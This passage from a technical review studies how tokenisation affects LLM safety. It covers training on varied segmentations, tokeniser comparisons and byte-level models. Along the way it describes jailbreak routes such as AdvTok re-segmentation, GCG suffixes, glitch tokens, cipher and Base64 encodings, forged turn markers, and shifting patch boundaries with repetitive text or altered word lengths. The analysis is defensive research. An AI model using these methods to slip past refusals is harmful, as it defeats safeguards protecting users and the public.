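Here ‖W‖ measures the size of the embedding table, d is the embedding length, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the weights in the rest of the model. The term with d is practically 1 for any real model. The proof first shows that swapping k tokens can move the embedded input by at most √2 × ‖W‖ × √k, then multiplies this by the most that the later steps can amplify a difference. Because of the square root, the limit on how far the output can move only doubles when an attacker changes four times as many tokens.

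The formula has no term for how the developer segmented the training text. Varied training could lower γ only by changing the weights, and Steger and colleagues don't calculate γ for either kind of model. The bound therefore doesn't confirm that varied training reduces the risk, although they present it as support for that conclusion.

The proof also treats a new segmentation as a one-for-one swap of tokens. But splitting "lower" into "low" and "er" moves every later token along by one place, so a single split can change the tokens in most positions of a long text. In the proof, C₁ grows with the number of tokens, but the stated theorem omits this factor.

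A direct measurement gives better support. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of the 1,000 most common English words, each split into its canonical tokens and in 50 random ways. Fine-tuning Llama-1b on varied segmentations brought the representations of the same word closer together, especially in the later layers, while fine-tuning on canonical segmentations did not.

### From letter questions to refusals

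Nobody has yet shown that varied training protects refusals. Counting letters is a favourable test case because canonical tokens hide the letters and smaller pieces reveal them, so varied training teaches the skill itself as well as robustness. The questions also take only a few forms and use words from a list of the 1,000 most common, whereas a model has to refuse harmful requests unlike any in its training. The only attack tested was a known method, run for ten steps in the follow-up tests, and a longer search might find more failures.

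In a less favourable test, Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions and evaluated it on similar questions in many languages. One version of the training data had 30 identical copies of each question in its canonical segmentation, and another had 30 copies with a wide range of segmentations.

| Training | Canonical input | Random segmentation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
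| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training on varied segmentations barely changed the original model's relative loss in accuracy, although Ghosh and Jyothi describe it as an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenisation. It raised accuracy on randomly segmented questions by 3 points, but training on repeated canonical questions gave 1.9 of those points. The varied copies prevented the small increase in sensitivity that came with canonical training.

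Several differences could explain why Llama-1b gained so much more. Its canonical fine-tuning had left it very brittle, while Qwen3 8B started with a small loss. Steger and colleagues also used far more questions and tested the model in the language it was trained in. Model size probably matters too, since Ghosh and Jyothi found that the loss on questions about a passage fell from 14.6% to 10.8% between the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Training on varied segmentations may therefore help large models less on ordinary tasks. Their refusals could still be fragile, because a model can understand a request in an unusual segmentation and still fail to refuse it when it should.

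Existing safety methods could be adapted to test this. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to answer a request wrapped in jailbreak wording the same way it answers the plain request. The target replies must come from the model being trained, because old replies from another version can damage unrelated abilities. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same principle to 100 harmful requests, each paired with a rewritten version, and tests it on 100 others. Both methods vary the wording around a request. A developer could vary the segmentation instead by recording the model's refusal of a request in its canonical segmentation, then training the model to give the same refusal to random segmentations of the same text.

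There seem to be no published results for such training. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, lists it as an open question. Geh and colleagues suggest going further by making safety part of pre-training, but they didn't test this either. Fine-tuning takes less compute than pre-training, and the CUTE results give some reason to try it first, since varied fine-tuning alone did more against the attack than varied pre-training alone.

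A proper test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same refusals, one with requests repeated in their canonical tokenisation and the other with requests segmented in varied ways. Without the repeated requests for comparison, the effect of extra training could be mistaken for an effect of variety, as Ghosh and Jyothi's figures show. The test should also include harmless requests with unusual segmentations, because a model could learn to refuse any request segmented that way.

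A service that accepts only text already blocks AdvTok by encoding messages canonically, so safety training on varied segmentations would add little protection against that attack. If the service randomises tokenisation as a defence, the training could preserve refusals that random splits would otherwise weaken. It might also help when models continue from non-canonical tokens that they sometimes write themselves, which re-encoding the user's message doesn't prevent. In the discussion of the LessWrong agenda, one researcher reports that such tokens made up 0% to 5% of a model's output, depending on the context, and almost none after English prompts.

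### Suffixes and encodings

None of these experiments tested adversarial suffixes, and varied training could make them more effective against random tokenisation. If a model responded the same way to every segmentation of a text, a suffix that worked in canonical tokens would still work when tokenised randomly. This may not happen in practice, since gibberish suffixes are unlike the text used in varied training, but anyone who combines varied training with random tokenisation should test for it.

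Encodings are a different problem because they change the characters. Training a model to treat "lower" and "low, er" alike doesn't teach it that the Base64 string bG93ZXI= has the same meaning. Better knowledge of letters might make the model better at decoding ciphers, which would help the attacker unless the model also got better at refusing.

Training on one kind of disguised text may not protect a model well against another. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), fine-tuning on examples with random character noise lowered the success rate of such noise by only 5.8 percentage points and that of Unicode attacks by 3.7, compared with a model given the same number of extra examples without attacks. By contrast, the same amount of training on sentences planted in the text lowered the success rate of planted-text attacks by about 20 points from a starting rate of 21.3%, even when the test used a different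 kind of planted text. The experiment varied characters rather than token boundaries, so it is only indirect evidence about segmentation, but it is a reason to test each disguise separately.

The 50-million-parameter model gives some evidence on typed errors. Steger and colleagues tested its pre-trained versions on TokSuite, a benchmark of spelling and formatting variations, using canonical tokens. With varied pre-training, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on text with typos from pressing neighbouring keys, but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on contractions. The percentages suggest that each group had only about 41 questions, so the model answered about five more correctly in the first group and seven fewer in the second. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 36.2%.

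### What the training costs

Training on varied segmentations takes more compute, but running the model doesn't if the service still encodes text canonically. Finer splits make each training example longer, and using several segmentations of each text adds more examples. StochasTok at its usual setting adds at most 10% to the length, but Ghosh and Jyothi's best results took 30 copies of every question. That many copies is practical for a small set of refusals but would take far too much compute for a whole pre-training corpus, where a developer would more likely use a single random segmentation of each text.

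Pre-training carries a larger risk to general ability. The next table gives the 50-million-parameter model's perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because small pieces are often easier to predict.

| Pre-training | Canonical text | 0.1 splits per token | 0.5 splits per token |
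|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.8 | 98.1 | 474.7 |
| StochasTok, 0.5 splits per token | 53.1 | 43.9 | 30.3 |

The varied model did much better on split text but worse on canonical text, which is what most users would give it. Its accuracy on four general benchmarks with canonical tokens was 1.8 to 5 points lower, partly because it had also learned to write non-canonical tokens, which leaves less probability for the canonical answers that the benchmarks compare. Sims and colleagues found no such loss on standard benchmarks with StochasTok, which normally uses a fifth as many splits.

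During fine-tuning, a developer can avoid this problem by varying only the question's segmentation and keeping the canonical segmentation for the answer. The model then learns to process fragmented text without learning to produce it. Steger and colleagues' fine-tuning results cover only the letter tasks, so they don't show how the training affects a model's other abilities.

Too much randomness can also undo the benefit. Chai and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with BPE-dropout on letter and substring tasks. A dropout rate of 0.2 often beat ordinary tokenisation, but rates of 0.6 and 0.8 did worse on most tasks. They blame this on training for only five passes through the data, since more varied input takes longer to learn, but they didn't train for longer to check.

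Those rates appear severe, judging by Steger and colleagues' split counts. At a rate of 0.75, their 15-word sentence breaks into tokens averaging about one and a half characters, so the model rarely gets a whole word. Chai and colleagues also conclude that moderate dropout makes models more resilient to typing errors, but they tested the dropout-trained models only on the letter and substring tasks.

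## Comparing tokenisers, and doing without subwords

Training on varied segmentations leaves the vocabulary unchanged. The developer of a new model could instead choose a different tokeniser or have the model read bytes, but comparing released models can't show whether either choice makes attacks harder. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 have different tokenisers, but they also differ in architecture, training data, length of training and safety training, and any of these could explain why a jailbreak works on one and not the other. The comparison in *TokenBreak* has the same problem, because each kind of tokeniser was used by a different family of classifiers.

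### Fourteen models that differ in their tokeniser

For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture, training set and number of training steps but different existing tokenisers. Each model has about a billion parameters, excluding its embedding tables, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Any entry shared by two vocabularies starts with the same random embedding in both models.

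The models still differ in total size, from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs larger embedding tables, as Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) note in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. They were also trained on different amounts of text, because 100 billion tokens cover about 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokeniser but only 100 gigabytes with ByT5's, which has a token for each byte. To check whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

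The benchmark starts from 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", in all five languages, plus 64 on arithmetic and science. Native speakers altered the language questions in ways that occur in real use, including typing errors, missing accents, look-alike letters, zero-width characters and text typed on a foreign keyboard. Other versions use mathematical notation or decorative Unicode letters. If a is the accuracy on the original questions and b the accuracy on the altered ones, the loss is

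(a − b) / a

so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. The table shows the loss for ten of the tokenisers.

| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors (English) | Noise (English) | Noise (other languages) | Decorative Unicode | Average of all 11 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
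| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

TokenMonster lost the least accuracy when the questions were altered, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Many tokenisers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster limits these variants. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that more consistent input helps the model. But the TokenMonster model was less accurate than other models on the unaltered questions.

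XGLM did so well on decorative letters because its normaliser applies NFKC, which turns them into plain ones. Without that column, its average would be 0.23, the same as Llama 3.2's, so its advantage comes from normalisation rather than its vocabulary. Normalisation also means the model can't write such characters itself.

The byte tokeniser tied for second place, with an average loss of 0.22 compared with 0.26 for Llama 3.2's. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size does. But when they trained larger models with the Llama tokeniser, the loss fell from 0.26 at 1 billion parameters to 0.22 at 7 billion, the same reduction that switching to bytes would give the 1-billion-parameter model.

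Lopardo and colleagues found that the best and worst of the 14 models were 4.5 percentage points apart on average on ordinary benchmarks. They also found that no tokeniser statistic, such as how well it compresses text, consistently predicted performance across 159 models in nine languages. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenisers all have vocabularies of around 256,000 entries, yet the models that use them are spread across the ranking. Developers therefore still have to train a model to find out how a tokeniser will affect it.

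### Why altered text isn't the same as an attack

The TokSuite models have no safety training and are tested on multiple-choice questions. The alterations are ones ordinary users might make, whereas an attacker would try many and keep whichever worked best against a particular model. A tokeniser with a low average loss could still fail seriously on a few inputs.

A guard that copes with misspellings will catch more disguised requests, but the main model it protects can answer more of them if it has the same ability, unless its refusals are equally robust. TokSuite's results are therefore more directly useful for choosing a guard's tokeniser. A better test for the main model would be to give all 14 models the same safety training and then attack them, but no one seems to have published such a study.

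### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has one ID for each of the 256 byte values and usually a few control tokens. "Lower" becomes five IDs, one per letter. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bolmo* that such models use UTF-8, the standard that turns characters into bytes, as their tokeniser, although people often call them tokeniser-free.

ByT5 is an early example of a model without subword tokens. TokSuite borrowed its tokeniser but not the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByT5 handled noisy text better than models with subword tokens, and was competitive with them after training on a quarter as much data. But ByT5 ran its whole network on every byte, which took a lot of compute because a typical subword token covers about four bytes.

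Newer designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes into longer units, often called patches. A small network reads the bytes and produces one list of numbers per patch, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. The large network does most of the computation, so longer patches reduce the total.

Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from Meta, sets patch boundaries with a separate small model that predicts each next byte. A new patch starts wherever the entropy of that prediction exceeds a threshold, meaning that the next byte is hard to guess. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" and the "e" after it are both hard to guess, so each starts a new patch. The rest of the name is easy to predict, so the second patch runs to the end of the name.

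Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns its boundaries along with everything else. For each byte, it computes a vector q from the current position and a vector k from the previous one, and gives a boundary between them the score

p = ½ × (1 − (q · k) / (|q| |k|))

H-Net starts a new patch if p is at least 0.5. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.6, p is 0.2 and the bytes stay together. If the similarity is −0.2, p is 0.6 and a new patch begins. H-Net can also repeat the process, grouping its patches into larger ones.

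### How well they handle noise

The table compares byte-level and subword models before and after changes to the text. The first three rows use HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible of four endings, with changes such as random capitals and missing letters. The last row, from *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), shows the percentage of programming problems solved.

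| Byte-level model | Subwords, clean | Bytes, clean | Subwords, altered | Bytes, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, 8 billion parameters | 79.1 | 80.6 | 56.9 | 64.3 |
| H-Net with two levels of grouping | 58.0 | 62.2 | 32.3 | 40.9 |
| Plain byte model without grouping | 54.5 | 40.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Code model, 7 billion parameters | 32.9 | 26.2 | 14.9 | 18.7 |

BLT and H-Net did better than subword models trained with similar compute, and their lead was larger on altered text. Hwang and colleagues also trained a plain byte model for comparison. Altering the text reduced its accuracy far less than its subword counterpart's, but it was so much less accurate on unaltered text that the two ended up level. A byte model therefore isn't necessarily more accurate than a subword model on altered text.

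More training data can also make up for subwords' weakness on altered text. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much data as BLT, matched its score of 64.3 on such text. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* found another way to get both benefits. Its model, trained mostly on compressed text, including ordinary tokens, solved 32.9% of clean problems and 19.1% of altered ones.

### What an attacker loses

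A plain byte model has no learned subwords, so it can't have an under-trained one like " SolidGoldMagikarp". It also encodes each text as exactly one sequence of byte IDs, so AdvTok would have no alternative tokenisations to search, even if the attacker could send IDs directly.

Some byte-level models keep part of the old subword vocabulary. Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo by converting existing subword models, and kept those models' embedding tables. For each byte, Bolmo finds the longest subword that ends there and adds that subword's row to the byte's embedding. With the toy vocabulary, the five letters of "lower" would add the rows for "l", "lo", "low", "e" and "lower". An under-trained row could therefore still affect the model, though the conversion trains it further. Minixhofer and colleagues say the old rows aren't strictly necessary, because a larger network for reading the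 bytes can generally do as well.

BLT also adds embeddings of longer byte strings to each byte's embedding. It takes the strings of three to eight bytes that end at that byte and uses a hash function to assign each one a row in an embedding table. Unrelated strings can share a row, so a rare string may get a row that was trained on other text. Nobody seems to have looked for the equivalent of glitch tokens in these tables.

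### What an attacker could still use

Even single bytes get unequal amounts of training. Thirteen of the 256 values never occur in valid UTF-8, so only someone who can send IDs directly could submit them. Others occur only in rare characters, which an attacker can submit as ordinary text. For example, most of the invisible variation selectors start with the same byte value, which is uncommon elsewhere.

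Forged turns remain possible too. If the model has control tokens for its turn markers, they need the same protection as in a subword model. If the markers are ordinary bytes, a user can type the same bytes, so the service would have to remove or alter them.

Adversarial suffixes would probably still work after the change too. A 20-token suffix has about 80 characters, and the 95 printable ASCII characters allow about 10¹⁵⁸ strings of that length, far more than the number of 20-token suffixes in Llama 2's vocabulary. GCG would no longer lose candidates to re-encoding, because an ASCII string always produces the same bytes. In a model that groups bytes into patches, changing one byte can move the patch boundaries, which might make GCG's gradient estimates less reliable, but a search like that of Nurlanov and colleagues doesn't need gradients.

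Switching to bytes also leaves a request written in Base64 or a cipher encoded, and it may make the model better at decoding the request. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained byte-level and subword models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest byte-level model scored 99.9% on the letter and word tasks in CUTE, while the subword model of the same size scored 80.8%.

### Boundaries that depend on the text

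In a model that groups bytes, an attacker might try to move the patch boundaries. BLT's boundaries depend on the preceding text, because repeated text is easy to predict. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed that patches grew longer in repetitive material such as multiple-choice questions. In their largest model, they reduced this effect by restarting the boundary predictor at each new line and by placing boundaries where entropy jumps instead of where it passes a fixed level. An attacker could still put repetitive text before a request on the same line, so that the large network runs fewer steps on the request.

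Where a model places patch boundaries can affect its answers. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) describes how entropy-based grouping does not start a new patch at a computed value, such as the result of a sum, when the model is limited to few patches. This happens because it is easy to predict that a digit comes next, even though working out which digit is hard. The effect also depends heavily on the design of the rest of the model. In a synthetic test reported in *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026), most of the penalty for splitting a calculation across patches disappeared once the network that writes the bytes could also use information from other patches. Neither paper tested attacks.

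H-Net is somewhat encouraging because it often puts a boundary between two words even after someone deletes the space, whereas Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser joined "put" to the start of "instructions". This does not settle whether someone searching for bad boundaries could find them.

Boundaries can also be an input that the attacker controls. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (Aleph Alpha Research, 2026) describes byte-level models with up to 70 billion parameters that group bytes into words by fixed rules. The example code in the model card for Aleph Alpha's *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft* passes the bytes and the word lengths to the model separately, so someone running the model could try changing the lengths, much as AdvTok changes segmentations. A service that accepts only text would calculate the lengths itself.

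Plain byte models don't entirely avoid the issue either. Wang and colleagues found that theirs learned to collect information at certain positions, often near the ends of words, even when the text had no spaces. An attacker might be able to manipulate these internal groupings too, but nobody seems to have tried.

### No published jailbreak tests

There seems to be no published study of attacks on a byte-level model with safety training. Aleph Alpha's models would be suitable targets, since anyone can download them. The company trained them on pairs of better and worse replies to make them helpful and, according to the model card, safe in some respects, and to make them refuse less often without good reason. The only result the card lists under "Safety" is for Winogender, a test of gender bias.

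If refusals in subword models depend on the particular tokens in the safety training, a byte-level model might refuse misspelled requests more reliably, because a typing error changes only a few of its input IDs. But its safety training would still consist mostly of normally spelled requests, so that training might also fail to carry over to disguised ones.

Researchers could test this with converted models, which reuse the main network of an existing model. Aleph Alpha built two of its models this way from Llama 3.1, and Bolmo was built from Olmo 3. Researchers could give the original and the converted model the same safety training, then attack both with misspellings, ciphers and suffixes. Comparing Aleph Alpha's finished model with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 would be less informative, because the companies' safety training differed.

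### What reading bytes costs

In the newest comparison, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues trained byte-level models without built-in patches. These models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but always worse than subword models trained with the same amount of compute.

Byte-level models process about four times as many positions as subword models of equal size, and this extra computation explains much of their advantage. When Wang and colleagues ran the text through a subword model's layers four times, most of the gap disappeared, and the subword model answered questions better than the byte-level one. The byte-level models were also the only ones with extra embeddings for short strings and an early training phase that averaged groups of four bytes, so the results don't isolate the effect of using bytes.

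Byte models can outperform subword models when they group bytes. H-Net with two levels of grouping averaged 58.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a subword model of 1.3 billion parameters trained with the same data and compute. At a smaller size, a plain byte model scored 44.1% and the subword model 53.3%. At 8 billion parameters, BLT averaged 61.1%, against 60.0% for a subword model with the same training compute, though Pagnoni and colleagues had lowered BLT's entropy threshold for the test, which improved its answers but made it take more steps. A version with longer patches needed less compute to run but scored 58.0%.

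The penalty may also depend on how a model generates text. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that the penalty shrinks as left-to-right models get larger, but remains large in masked diffusion models, which fill in missing pieces of a text.

Converting an existing model takes much less training than building a new one. Bolmo needed 39.3 billion tokens of further training, less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget, and stayed competitive with the original on standard benchmarks. Aleph Alpha's conversion of Llama 3.1 8B has about 10% fewer parameters than the original. On one set of exam questions, its word-length units averaged 5.2 bytes, compared with 4.3 for Llama's tokens. It scored almost as well as the original on those questions (65.7% against 66.8%) and better on most German tests, but worse on general trivia (62.3% against 69.5%).
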